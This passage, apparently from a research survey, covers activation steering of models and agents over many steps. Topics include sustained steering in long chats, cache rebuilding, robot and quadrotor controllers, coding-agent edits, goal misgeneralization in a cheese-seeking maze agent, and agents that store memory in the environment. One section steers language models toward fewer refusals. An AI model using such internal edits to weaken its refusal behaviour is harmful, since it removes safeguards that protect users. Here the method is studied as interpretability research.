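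*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) tested sustained steering of Qwen3-8B over 20 turns, keeping the cache throughout. The steering was meant to bring one of five concepts into every reply. After the first question came a fixed series of follow-ups that made sense only given the conversation so far. Another language model judged whether each reply was both fluent and related to the concept.

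| Method | Replies passing at the first turn | Replies passing at the last turn |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | 36% | 10% |
| Linear-AcT | 52% | 37% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Contrastive covariance steering | 93% | 80% |

Contrastive activation addition uses the standard steering vector, a difference between two averages. It failed mainly because the model got stuck repeating text. Linear-AcT transforms the activations in several layers instead of adding one vector. Contrastive covariance steering, the paper's own method, filters out the parts of a steering vector that also vary with other concepts, such as an incidental topic or writing style.

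The filtered vector's success shows that steering every token doesn't have to ruin a long conversation. With this vector, the share of replies that expressed the concept rose from 95% to 98%, so the decline in its combined score must come from less fluent writing, not from the steering wearing off.

Xenos and colleagues attribute the other methods' decline to the persistent cache, but their test does not isolate that cause. A repeated phrase in the text encourages more repetition even without an edited cache. The system prompt also lost 20 points without any activation edit, so something else about a long conversation makes the task harder. The researchers also chose each method's strength using the first turn, when the model had no earlier replies to read. A weaker setting might have done worse at the start and better at the end.

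The system prompt is also the closest thing in this test to a one-time edit, since its tokens enter the cache once and later turns are added after them. Its influence declined, which suggests that a brief edit could also lose influence over many turns. Zhu and Zhu tested single responses and call for tests on longer responses and on tasks that need control at several stages.

### Rebuilding the transcript at every turn

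Pinto studies agents whose program discards the cache between turns. At each turn, the program rebuilds the whole transcript as text and the model processes it from the beginning, which is called re-encoding. In Pinto's experiments, the steering stays on during re-encoding and applies at every position, so the model computes altered keys and values for the old tokens again. Re-encoding therefore does not guarantee that only the text carries over.

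Pinto acknowledges that if the steering is the same at every turn, a correctly reused cache would be numerically equivalent to a rebuilt one. Re-encoding therefore protects against errors in how a program handles the cache, but it does not remove the contamination that Kang and colleagues describe. Where the steering applies at the next turn determines what re-encoding removes.

| Cache between turns | Steering at the next turn | What remains of the earlier edits |
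|---|---|---|
| Kept | Continues or stops | Altered keys and values, and the text |
| Rebuilt | Continues at every position | Altered keys and values, made again, and the text |
| Rebuilt | Continues on new tokens only | The text |
| Rebuilt | Stops | The text |

A useful release test would stop the steering after some turns and then continue each run twice, once with the cache kept and once with it rebuilt. The text is the same in both, so any difference would come from the stored activity. The table also implies that if an agent's program rebuilds the transcript at every turn, Prefix Steering's edit to the original prompt token disappears from the cache after the first turn unless the program makes it again.

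Pinto tried to measure the effect of keeping the cache, with 7,400 runs under each arrangement. One set of runs covered 199 test items and the other 200. The analysis plan required both sets to cover the same items, so Pinto left the main comparison unscored. The size of the effect in these agents is still unknown.

It is also unclear how often the control mattered, because an agent that finishes in one turn has no transcript to re-encode. At the steering strength that gave half the full effect, Pinto could show that the control applied across five turns in at least 73% of runs for Llama-3.1-8B, but in the weakest case Pinto accepted, that minimum was 4%.

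### The same strength in a chat and in an agent

Pinto's main experiment tests whether a steering strength chosen in ordinary chat has the same effect when the model works as an agent. The steering makes the model refuse requests more often or less often. The model receives a request on its own in the chat condition and the same request within a ReAct prompt in the agent condition. ReAct is a format in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, which in this experiment are dummies that return fixed results.

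In an earlier paper, Pinto summarized each model by a single ratio, the effect of steering in the agent divided by its effect in chat. Pinto called a model an amplifier if its ratio was above 1 and an attenuator if it was below 1. In the newer paper, Pinto rejects that classification because the ratio crossed 1 as steering strength varied in all five cases Pinto could check. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio ran from 0.07 to 1.11, and for one Qwen model, from 10.05 down to 0.84.

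The ratio between the steering effects in the two settings can change with steering strength, because the effect follows an S-shaped curve that can rise at a different strength in each setting. The ratio is extreme when only one setting has begun to respond and close to 1 once both have nearly reached their maximum. Pinto now reports the strength that gives half the full effect in each setting.

| Model and direction of steering | Half-effect strength in chat | Half-effect strength in the agent |
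|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, more refusals | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, more refusals | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, more refusals | 33.0 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fewer refusals | 17.0 | 6.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B, fewer refusals | 17.9 | 12.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, more refusals | 2,320 | 1,434 |

Strengths are comparable only within a row, because each model's activity has its own scale. In four of the six cases, the agent clearly needed less steering than the chat model. For Qwen2.5-3B, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. Only the Llama agent needed more steering, but the confidence interval for that difference included zero when Pinto excluded the highest strengths, as a stricter rule in the analysis plan required. Pinto left out two other cases because their fitted half-effect strengths were outside the range in which the measurement was reliable.

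The shift may not be due to the agent format alone, since the chat prompt contains an instruction bearing on compliance that the agent prompt lacks. The agent prompt is also three to five times as long, and Pinto steers every position, so the same nominal strength changes many more tokens. When Pinto edited the same kinds of position in both settings, the shift kept its direction. The additional positions strengthened the steering but explained less than half of the difference.

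## Edits that respond to the agent's situation

Pinto's steering used one vector at one strength for every token, whatever the agent was doing. Schedules that weaken an edit over a response depend only on how much the model has written. Bush and colleagues' direction edit in Sokoban did respond to the agent, since it stopped once the agent or box had passed a marked square. Other researchers have written programs that use the agent's activity during an episode to determine whether to edit and how strongly. These programs often do better than a constant edit, but some of what they achieve may come from the program rather than the agent's network.

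### A constant gate in robot models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot. In the models that Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, studied, a part of the network known as the action expert generates the motor commands. COAST edits the action expert's activity at one layer. (The method of the same name that Zhu and Zhu tested on language models is unrelated.)

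The researchers run the robot 15 times on a task and record its activity in successful and failed runs. From each group they compute a conceptor, a matrix that preserves directions in which the activity varies a lot and shrinks the others. A direction with variance λ keeps the fraction

μ = λ / (λ + α⁻²)

where α is an adjustable setting. They combine the two conceptors into a matrix C that preserves what the success conceptor keeps and the failure conceptor does not. The edit is

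h' = [(1 − β)I + βC]h

where h is the activity at the chosen layer, I is the matrix that changes nothing, and β sets the strength.

If α = 1 and a direction has a variance of 9 in successes and 0.25 in failures, the success conceptor multiplies activity in that direction by 0.9, the failure conceptor by 0.2, and C by 0.73. If another direction has a variance of 9 in both groups, C multiplies its activity by only 0.10. With β = 0.5, the edit multiplies activity in the first direction by 0.87 and in the second by 0.55. Unlike a steering vector, this gate removes a fixed fraction of the activity in each direction.

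The main version applies the same matrix throughout the episode. A "per-step" version uses several matrices, but its steps are the rounds of refinement in which the model turns noise into a single movement command, not successive decisions by the robot.

| Model and benchmark | Unsteered success | Gain from a standard steering vector | Gain from the constant gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 43% | 4 points | 33 points |
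| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40% | 2 points | 15 points |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59% | 3 points | 16 points |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32% | 4 points | 13 points |

The largest gain calls for some caution because the researchers used an early training checkpoint. Fully trained models rarely fail on LIBERO-10, and the researchers needed a model that failed often enough to supply examples.

Miao and colleagues also tracked activity throughout each run, along the direction that best separates normal successes from normal failures. In steered runs that succeeded, the activity stayed close to the average for normal successes the whole time. In steered runs that failed, it either moved only partway toward that average or returned completely to the course of a normal failure.

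The gate was on in all of these runs, so a sustained edit does not necessarily hold the activity where the experimenter wants it. The network computes new activity from each new observation, and the gate only rescales it. If the robot has knocked a cup over, the next image shows a fallen cup, no matter how the experimenter edited the previous step. Miao and colleagues take the match between activity and outcome as evidence that these regions of activity are linked to task execution. However, activity that returns to a failure-like state may cause the robot to fail, or a robot that is already failing may see things that produce failure-like activity.

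### Why averages over a trip miss the choice of route

The same ambiguity arises when researchers build a vector. If they label every step of a run by its outcome, the vector may represent what follows a good decision rather than what produces one. *Policy Gradient Steering* demonstrates this in its two-route gridworld, where the policy is feedforward and receives the same observation at the start of every trip.

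At the start square, the activity is identical whichever route the agent is about to take. Subtracting one route's activity from the other's gives zero there, so the choice itself contributes nothing to the vector. The vector comes entirely from squares the agent reaches after choosing.

In the eight-step ring, activity from those later squares can even favor the wrong move. After the first move, the trip along the left side and the top has three moves up and four to the right, while the other trip has four up and three to the right. A vector meant to favor the left side therefore contains slightly more activity from moves to the right, which is the wrong direction at the start square.

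The paper's alternative, from which it takes its name, gives credit to actions instead of comparing activity. For trips that the policy itself generated, the vector is the average over all steps of

(G_t − b(o_t)) ∇_h log π(a_t | o_t)

The gradient on the right-hand side is the change in activity that would most increase the probability of the action the agent took. G_t is the reward from that step onward, and b(o_t) is a baseline, such as the average reward from that square. Suppose half the trips go by the left side and score +1, and the other half score −1. The baseline at the start is then 0, so the update adds the change that favors going up to the vector and subtracts the change that favors going right. On each later square, every trip's score equals the baseline, so those steps contribute nothing.

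Without steering, the policy took the upper route in 43% of trips. The standard difference of averages gave 41%, COAST gave 49%, and the gradient-based vector gave 82%. One example trip per route was enough to reach the same 82%.

The successful vector was also constant and applied at every step, so the averaged vector failed because of how the researchers built it, and a better schedule would not have helped. Averaged vectors may work better in robot tasks, because a robot that is about to fail often already sees something different from one that is about to succeed.

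### Deciding when to steer from a feature's history

*SteerAct* compares how activity rises and falls over a run, as well as its average level. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the robot model's activity as a sum of many fixed directions, only a few of which are active at once. A feature is one of these directions together with its level of activity. The method picks one feature for each task and steers along that feature's direction.

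To pick the feature, the researchers collect 24 runs of the task, some successful and some failed. For each feature, they take the activity at three successive decisions and note the order of the three values. Activities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, for example, have the order lowest, highest, middle. They count how often each of the six possible orders occurs, repeat the count for values two decisions apart, and add a few summary statistics, which gives 18 numbers per run. They choose the feature for which these numbers differ most between successes and failures, allowing for the variation within each group.

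During a new run, the steering program does the following before each decision:

1. It adds the feature's current activity to the history and recomputes the 18 numbers.
2. It checks whether the history is long enough, and similar enough to the 24 reference runs, for a comparison to mean anything. This is the support gate.
3. It checks whether the history is closer to the failures than to the successes. This is the failure gate.
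4. If both gates are open, it tries strengths between −10 and 10 and applies the one predicted to bring the history closest to the successes. Otherwise it leaves the activity alone.

Each gate opens or closes only after several consecutive results in the same direction. With the model π0.5, average success rose from 69.0% to 77.7% on nine two-armed tasks in the RoboTwin benchmark and from 62.3% to 71.9% on nine tasks for robot hands. On three real-robot tasks with 30 trials each, it rose from 31.1% to 52.2%.

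COAST scored 68.4% on the same RoboTwin tasks, slightly below the unsteered model. But this test used the version of COAST that draws only on successful runs. In Miao and colleagues' tests on LIBERO-10, that version gained 20 points, while the version that also uses failures gained 33. The RoboTwin comparison therefore did not include the strongest constant gate.

A separate set of eight tasks gives better evidence about timing, because it keeps the feature and its direction the same and changes only the rule for switching the edit on.

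| When the program may edit | Average success |
|---|---|
| Never | 23.6% |
| After 10 decisions | 24.6% |
| After 20 decisions | 24.9% |
| At any time (no gates) | 22.4% |
| When the failure gate is open | 23.1% |
| When the support gate is open | 29.9% |
| When both gates are open | 36.1% |

With no gates, the edit was useless or slightly harmful, even though the program still set its strength at every decision. With both gates, the same direction raised success by more than 12 points. Each row covers 1,600 episodes, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

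Adjusting the strength mattered less. On RoboTwin, keeping the gates but fixing the strength at 1 gave 75.8%, about two points below the adaptive version. With 1,800 episodes per setting, that difference is only about 1.4 standard errors.

The gates change both the amount and the timing of edits, and *SteerAct* does not compare them with the same number of edits made at random times. The paper acknowledges that its evidence on timing comes from removing gates and using fixed delays, and that it did not separate the effect of the task's phase from that of the robot's state at that moment.

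The steering program also has a memory. If it has recorded something that happened 20 decisions earlier, that event can still affect the actions of a policy that discards all its activity between decisions. After each edit, the program measures the feature again and stores the edited value, so its later checks are partly based on its own edits. The stored history could start to resemble a success before the robot is doing any better. A release test that switches off the whole program removes this memory along with the edits, so it would measure only carry-over in the policy and the world.

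### A second policy that sets the edits

Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, replaced the hand-written rule with a learned one. Their base policy flies eight simulated quadrotors to their goals around obstacles, and its weights stay fixed. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer of 30 activations as features, and the researchers select the features that correlate most with the behavior they want to change. At every step, a small second network, the steering policy, sets two numbers for each selected feature:

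ℓ' = mℓ + c

Here ℓ is the feature's activity, m is a multiplier between 0.5 and 10, and c is an offset between −0.1 and 0.1. The program converts the edited features back into activations, and the rest of the base policy turns those into rotor thrusts. Reinforcement learning trains the steering policy with a reward for the new behavior and penalties for crashes. The steering policy's inputs include the selected features, its previous edit and information about the task.

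The researchers tested three behaviors in 1,000 simulated environments each.

| Behavior | Measure | Base policy | With the steering policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a set velocity | Average error | 0.322 m/s | 0.085 m/s |
| Flying in a square formation | Relative error in spacing | 0.280 | 0.086 |
| Avoiding surveillance cameras | Sightings per episode | 3,597 | 1,151 |

The robots still flew safely. The share of collision-free episodes fell by at most 2.6 points, from 99.1% to 96.5% in the camera task. Passing the activity through the autoencoder without editing it left the formation error at 0.284, so the improvement came from the edits.

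A constant push along one feature did far worse. It reduced the velocity error only to 0.305 m/s, and in the formation task it raised the error to 0.466 and left 22.3% of episodes free of collisions. A formation needs different corrections from different robots at different moments, so it is not surprising that one constant push failed. But the constant edit also used only one feature and was not trained on the reward. To isolate the value of responding to the situation, the researchers could train a constant edit on the same features with the same reward.

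### Coding agents that think or act too much

A language-model agent that fixes software may take more than a hundred turns on one task. *TACT* (Sui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways such agents go wrong. An overthinking agent keeps reasoning about information it already has. An overacting agent keeps issuing commands without taking in the results or gathering new evidence.

The researchers labeled individual steps as overthinking, overacting or well calibrated. For each kind of failure, they found a direction in the agent's activations that leads from well-calibrated steps toward that failure. Their edit measures how far the activations lie along each direction and pulls them back if they have gone too far. On average across three benchmarks, it raised the share of tasks solved by 5.8 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B and 4.8 for a Gemma model.

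Luan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback*, rebuilt the method and give formulas for its two versions. If z is the position along one direction, in standard deviations from the average, then

Cap: z' = clip(z, −k, k)

Gate: z' = z + λ(clip(z, −k, k) − z)

The clip function returns z if it is within the limits and the nearest limit otherwise. With k = 2, both versions leave a position of 1 unchanged. Cap moves a position of 3.5 to 2, while Gate moves it to 2.75 with λ = 0.5 and to 1.25 with λ = 1.5. The rule applies at every step but changes nothing while the activity is within bounds, as in Taufeeque and colleagues' edits to the Sokoban plan.

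Luan and colleagues then added a program that chooses k or λ from eight candidates at every turn. For each candidate, it predicts where the edited activity would lie and scores how well that fits the calibrated range. It combines these scores with what it has learned from the outcomes of earlier tasks. They compared this program with fixed settings and with a simpler program that chooses one setting per task.

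| Editing rule | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 55.0% | 28.1% |
| Cap, fixed setting | 62.0% | 32.6% |
| Cap, one choice per task | 62.0% | 31.5% |
| Cap, new choice every turn | 65.0% | 34.8% |
| Gate, fixed setting | 57.0% | 30.3% |
| Gate, one choice per task | 58.0% | 27.0% |
| Gate, new choice every turn | 63.0% | 32.6% |

The fixed Cap accounts for most of the improvement over no edit. Choosing the setting again at every turn added three points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.2 points (two of the 89 tasks) on Terminal-Bench. The comparison also lacks a program that picks one of the eight settings at random every turn, so some of the extra gain could come simply from varying the setting.

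The researchers' simulations don't settle this either, because the turn-by-turn program did about as well when its predictive scores were pure noise. One setting was the best on average in every simulated task, so a program could succeed by finding that setting and keeping it. The simulations don't show whether a real coding agent needs different settings at different turns.

### Correct decisions that an edit spoils

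An edit can correct some failures and cause others, but the share of tasks solved reflects only the net effect. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, count the corrections and the new failures separately. They study the point at which a language model chooses whether to call a tool, ask for missing information, answer directly or decline.

SAKIKO runs the model once without an edit and uses a probe to detect signs of a particular mistake, such as calling a tool when it should have asked a question. If the probe's confidence is high enough, the system runs the same input again and adds a vector for that mistake at an earlier layer. Otherwise, it keeps the original decision.

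On Phi-3.5-mini, the probe triggered the edit on 200 of the model's mistakes. The model then switched to the right option in 107 cases, switched to a different wrong option in 46, and repeated the original mistake in 47. The probe also triggered the edit on 93 correct decisions, and 52 of these became wrong, so the net gain was 55 correct decisions.

The edit turned more than half of the correct decisions it touched into wrong ones. Making the probe stricter did not help. Even at a confidence threshold of 0.9, the share stayed above half, because the probe's confidence was about the same on the decisions the edit ruined as on those that stayed correct.

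When a user asks for flights, changing the model's choice from searching to asking corrects an error if the request leaves out the departure city, but causes a needless question if the request is complete. These are fixed-state tests of one decision each, and in a full episode the two errors could have very different consequences. A needless question usually adds one turn, but an invented departure city could lead to the wrong booking.

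Results differed on other models. On Qwen3-8B, the edit corrected 38 mistakes and made no correct decisions wrong, although it acted on only six correct decisions. On Mistral-7B, the chosen vector produced a net gain of 12 correct decisions, but its reverse gained 19 and random vectors gained 29 on average, so the gain from the chosen vector is not evidence that its direction matters.

### What the controller contributes

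An edit that adjusts to the agent's situation is a controller, and its success may reflect the information the controller uses. Suppose an experimenter has four vectors that make the policy in the ring go up, down, left or right, and a program with a map picks one at every step. The program could send the agent to any open square, or twice around the ring. This would show that the edited activity determines the next move, but not that the policy represents that square or a lap.

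The camera task is a real case of this. Das and colleagues' base policy had no camera inputs and was trained without cameras. It supplies the ability to fly, but only the steering policy receives information about cameras, so the decision to avoid one has to come from the steering policy.

Researchers can reply that they limit what the controller can do. It acts at one or a few layers, along directions fixed in advance, and the original network still has to turn the edited activity into behavior. Das and colleagues have some evidence that the network's later layers contribute to the result. They trained another program to correct the rotor commands directly, with the same reward and the same amount of practice, and its formation error was 0.247, compared with 0.086 for edits inside the network.

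The camera task has all these restrictions, yet the robots still avoided cameras that the base policy could not detect. Restricting the site and the directions limits how much information the controller can pass to the network at each step, but not where that information comes from. Even one number can convey a lot of information if the controller sets it again at every decision. *SteerAct*'s range of −10 to 10, in steps of 0.5, allows 41 values each time.

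Matched random controls give stronger evidence. They keep the rule for when to edit but replace the chosen vector with random ones of the same size. For Qwen3-8B, Li and Li tried 59 random vectors, and none corrected more than 8 mistakes, while the chosen vector corrected 38. The controller's timing alone therefore cannot explain the result. But shifting the model's output scores instead, without editing anything inside the network, corrected 37. The random controls show that later layers respond to the chosen vector's particular direction, but not that the unedited model makes its decision there.

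Another control would keep the direction of the edits but stop their strength from depending on the agent's current situation. Researchers could record the strengths that a controller used in one episode and replay them, decision by decision, in another episode of the same task. The difference in performance between the agent in the replay and one with a live controller would measure how much it helps to adjust the edits to the situation. *SteerAct*'s fixed delays partly serve as such a control, but they do not match the number or strength of the edits.

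Neither control can show that the original, unsteered policy relies on the edited feature. *Policy Gradient Steering* likewise cautions that its vectors' effects on behavior do not establish what the vectors mean or how the network works. To test reliance, researchers would have to remove the controller, hold the feature at its average in runs that normally succeed, and check whether the agent then makes the mistakes that the controller had been correcting.

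## Sustained edits compared with changes to the environment

To make a memoryless policy act on an imaginary goal, an experimenter has to keep editing its activations, as the robot controllers did. Moving the real goal once is enough, because it stays in its new place in the simulator.

This difference comes only from how long each change lasts. If the experimenter moved the goal for a single step and then put it back, a memoryless policy would take one altered action and then continue as usual from wherever that action left it, just as it would after a one-time edit. The fair comparison for a permanently moved goal is therefore a sustained edit, not a one-time edit.

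Mini and colleagues made what appears to be the earliest direct comparison of the two, in the maze-solving network mentioned at the start.

### A mouse that looks for cheese

The agent is a mouse that starts in the bottom-left corner of a maze and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. At every step, its network passes a picture of the whole maze through 15 convolutional layers and produces probabilities for five actions (the four directions and staying put). The network has no memory of earlier steps. During training, the cheese was always within the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

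When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner instead. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one shortest path between any two squares. The decision square is where the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate. In 5,239 mazes with such a square, the unedited mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The mouse was less likely to go to the cheese when any of these distances was large.

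Moving the real cheese doesn't always redirect the mouse, so even an edit that perfectly imitated the move would fail in some mazes. The edit should therefore be judged against what the mouse does when the cheese really moves.

### Copying the cheese's location from another maze

About halfway through the network, the activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels and found eleven whose high values appear where the cheese is. They tested these eleven by replacing their activity with the same channels' activity from a second maze.

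Across 200 mazes, the patch changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The walls usually differ between the two mazes in both conditions, so most of the effect must come from the cheese's location. The 11% means that either the channels also carry something else that affects the action, or mixing activity from two mazes disturbs the network a little.

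Moving the real cheese from one distant spot to another would often leave the best action at a given square unchanged, and the mouse might have been heading for the corner anyway, so the 40% does not imply a 60% failure rate. Estimating the failure rate would require knowing how often moving the real cheese to the donor's location would have changed the action in those 200 mazes, and that figure is missing.

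The effect looks much weaker in a second measurement, in which Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. The average was 1.26% for patches from mazes with randomly placed cheese and 0.88% when the cheese location matched. For eleven other randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%, so only the cheese-tracking channels had more effect when the location could differ. These averages are small partly because most squares in a maze are corridors with only one sensible way forward, while the 40% figure comes from squares where there is a real choice.

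### Pointing the mouse at a chosen square

The researchers also wrote a false location into the channels by hand. In channel 55, they set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5, at the grid point corresponding to the target square. The mouse often went toward that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, although the edit didn't work for some targets.

To compare this edit with a moved piece of cheese, they took the cheese out of the maze, picked a target square and computed a score:

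P = (π(a_0 | s_0) × π(a_1 | s_1) × … × π(a_{t−1} | s_{t−1}))^{1/t}

The squares s_0 to s_t form the shortest path from the start to the target, and each π is the probability that the policy takes the next step along it with the edit switched on. The score is the geometric mean of these probabilities, so a long path does not score lower just because it is long.

In 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647 over all target squares. Raising one activation in each of the eleven channels by a smaller amount, +1.0, gave 0.695. Placing real cheese on the target did better than either edit, though Mini and colleagues show this with heatmaps and give no average. Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to reach, but the edits improved on the unedited policy at every distance.

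The score can make an edit look more successful than it would be in an episode. Suppose a path has nine steps along corridors, where the mouse goes the right way 95% of the time, and one step at a fork, where it does so only 5% of the time. The score is 0.71, higher than either of the averages above, but the mouse would walk straight to the target in only about 3% of episodes.

The score also doesn't measure what the mouse does after it arrives. As in the ring, reaching the place targeted by an edit doesn't end the episode as reaching a real goal would, so the mouse could stay there until time ran out or wander off.

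### Subtracting the cheese

Another edit was meant to make the mouse ignore cheese that was still in the maze. The researchers ran the network twice with the mouse at the start, once with the cheese and once without, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They subtracted this difference, the "cheese vector", from the layer's activations wherever the mouse was in the maze.

At the start square, where the cheese vector was computed, subtracting it is certain to give the activity of a maze without cheese. Suppose a layer has only two activations, which are (1, 3) with the cheese and (0, 2) without it. The cheese vector is the difference, (1, 1), so subtracting it from (1, 3) gives (0, 2). Now suppose that at a later square the activations would be (4, 1) with the cheese and (2, 1) without it. Subtracting the old vector gives (3, 0), which matches neither, because the vector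 was computed from the cheese's effect when the mouse was at the start square.

In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability of turning toward the cheese at the decision square. In two mazes that the researchers show in detail, the mouse acted at every square as it did when they removed the real cheese, but in a third it did not. Adding the vector did not change how often the mouse went for the cheese.

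The vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two tiles of its position in the first maze, though the researchers judged this from examples rather than counts. This suggests that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one location instead of reducing a general attraction to cheese. It may also explain why adding the vector did nothing, since the network already detects visible cheese.

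A second vector had the opposite pattern. The researchers opened a path to the extreme top-right corner of a maze, which makes the mouse more inclined to go there, and took the difference in activity with and without the path. Adding this vector drew the mouse toward the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Turner, who supervised the project, had no explanation for this. Turner also found that the corner vector often worked in other mazes, although one from a small maze drew the mouse to the middle of a larger one. At 20 times the normal strength, the action probabilities broke down.

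The network was one of 15, each trained with the cheese in a corner block of a different size. Turner tested the cheese vector on the others and found that it worked on all those that ever go out of their way for cheese, though less clearly on the one trained with a two-by-two block.

### Which results are rollouts

| What the researchers measured | What they changed | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
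| Most likely action at the decision square, 200 mazes | Eleven channels, copied from another maze | Fixed-state test |
| Average change in action probabilities, 30 mazes | Eleven channels, copied from another maze | Fixed-state test at every open square |
| Path score for each target square | One activation, eleven activations, or the real cheese | Fixed-state tests combined along one path |
| Probability of turning toward the cheese, 100 mazes | Cheese vector or corner vector | Fixed-state test |
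| Whether the mouse reaches the cheese, 5,239 mazes | Nothing | Free rollout |

None of the figures for edited networks comes from counting finished episodes, but this matters less than it would for an agent with a memory. The action probabilities at every square, computed with the edit on, determine how likely each route is, so the researchers could calculate the results of free rollouts from fixed-state tests at every square. Tests at the decision square alone would not be enough, because an edited mouse might take the right turn and then come back.

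### Why the two kinds of change can disagree

Mini and colleagues conclude from the gap between 0.695 and the score for real cheese that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits they had not found. That is plausible, but the edit also differs from real cheese in ways unrelated to missing channels. It raises one activation per channel, whereas real cheese produces a whole pattern. Each activation in the 16-by-16 grid covers an area about 1.6 maze squares wide, so the edit cannot pick out a single square of the 25-by-25 maze. The researchers also chose the edit strengths by trial.

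Activation patching could distinguish these explanations. The experimenter would run the same maze with the cheese moved and the mouse on the same square, copy only the eleven channels' activations into the original run, and repeat this at every square the mouse reaches. The location, pattern and strength of the edit would then be right, so any remaining difference from the effect of moving the cheese would come from the other 117 channels. Copying all 128 channels would exactly reproduce that effect, because everything later in the network depends on them.

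Another cause of disagreement is that a fixed edit does not change as the agent moves. The cheese vector has this weakness, as did the constant push that Das and colleagues tried on their quadrotors. Recomputing the patch at every square would address this problem too.

An edit can also have side effects, such as the breakdown Turner saw at high strengths, and a matched control helps to measure them. In the patching test's control, the action changed in 11% of cases even though the cheese was in the same place.

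Changing the environment may be less precise than sustaining an edit. Moving the cheese alters all three of the distances that predict the mouse's choice, and may change which square is the decision square. Changes that leave the cheese in place may also be imprecise. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a similar cheese maze, notes that edits to the layout can change whether the mouse can reach the cheese.

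Déletang and colleagues built a small example in which two cues change together. An agent walks down a corridor and turns left or right to collect a pill. During training, the floor type (grass or sand) always matched the pill's side, and the agent found the pill in about 99% of runs. When the researchers moved the pill and let the floor type vary at random, the agent found it only about half the time, because it had learned to follow the floor. A second agent, trained on every combination of floor and pill, still found the pill 99.6% of the time. If an experimenter had changed the floor and the pill together, both agents would have seemed to follow the pill. An edit to the first agent's representation of the pill would then have seemed to fail, even though the agent had never relied on the pill.

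*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses mazes that make such cues easier to separate. The goal is one of 12 objects, made from three colors and four shapes, and some mazes also include a distractor object that gives no reward. Researchers can therefore change the color of the goal or the distractor without changing its shape or position.

A mouse may behave the same way after an edit as after a real change to the maze, even if its internal activations differ. For example, a strong edit to one channel could make up for ten channels that the experimenter left alone, and the mouse would still go to the right square. Shih and colleagues point out that edits with the same effect on behavior need not correspond to a single internal representation. Agreement over many squares and many mazes is better evidence than agreement at one fork, because errors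 that cancel in one place are unlikely to cancel everywhere.

### Edits attached to a place

An experimenter can also tie an edit to a location instead of a schedule. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studies agents that learn to reach whatever goal they receive. The agents tended to head for places whose internal representation resembled the goal's, even when a shorter path led to the goal. The researchers gave every position in one room of a four-room world the negative of the goal's representation, and the agent took other routes to the goal. When a patch of the world had a representation like the goal's, the agent often detoured into it.

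Such an edit lasts much like a moved goal does, because it applies whenever the place comes up and nobody has to decide when to use it. But the paper interprets similarity to the goal as an implicit reward signal, so some of the effect may come from what the agent learns while the edit is in place. The maze-solving network, by contrast, had finished learning before anyone edited it.

### A push that shows where an agent keeps its memory

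Changing the environment can also show that a function the experimenter had attributed to the network is actually performed by the environment. Déletang and colleagues tested this with two agents in a wide corridor that ends in a left and a right turn. A tile at the start is either grass or sand, depending on which end holds the reward. The agent can see only one tile in each direction, so it soon loses sight of this cue.

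One agent had a recurrent memory, and the other was a convolutional network that discards all its activity at every step. Both chose the correct end in at least 97.7% of runs, so an observer could easily have concluded that both remembered the cue. Both also moved to one side of the corridor soon after seeing the cue.

After three steps, the researchers pushed the agent across to the opposite wall and then let it continue without further interference.

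| Agent | Correct end, grass cue | Correct end after a push, grass cue | Correct end, sand cue | Correct end after a push, sand cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recurrent memory | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Without memory | 99.0% | 10.7% | 97.7% | 0.4% |

The second agent used the wall as its memory by going to the side that matched the cue and then following whichever wall was nearest. The push replaced this stored cue with the other one, as a memory transplant does in a recurrent network. The repeated 99.6% probably means that the agent with a memory never failed. The estimates start by assuming one success and one failure, so about 250 runs without a mistake would give that figure.

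A brief activation edit could also have a lasting effect on the memoryless agent, as in the ring. If an experimenter edited the agent's activations only at the first step or two, so that it acted on the wrong cue, it would follow the wrong wall to the wrong end. Pushing the agent back to the other wall would undo the edit's effect.

The push is also limited, because it tests only the way of storing the cue that the researchers suspected. An agent that stored the cue in another way, such as by arriving a step early or late, could pass the test without any internal memory.

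### Moving the goal for a language-model agent

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison in text. Its agent is gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. At each step, the agent receives the whole grid as rows of symbols, reasons in writing and outputs one move.

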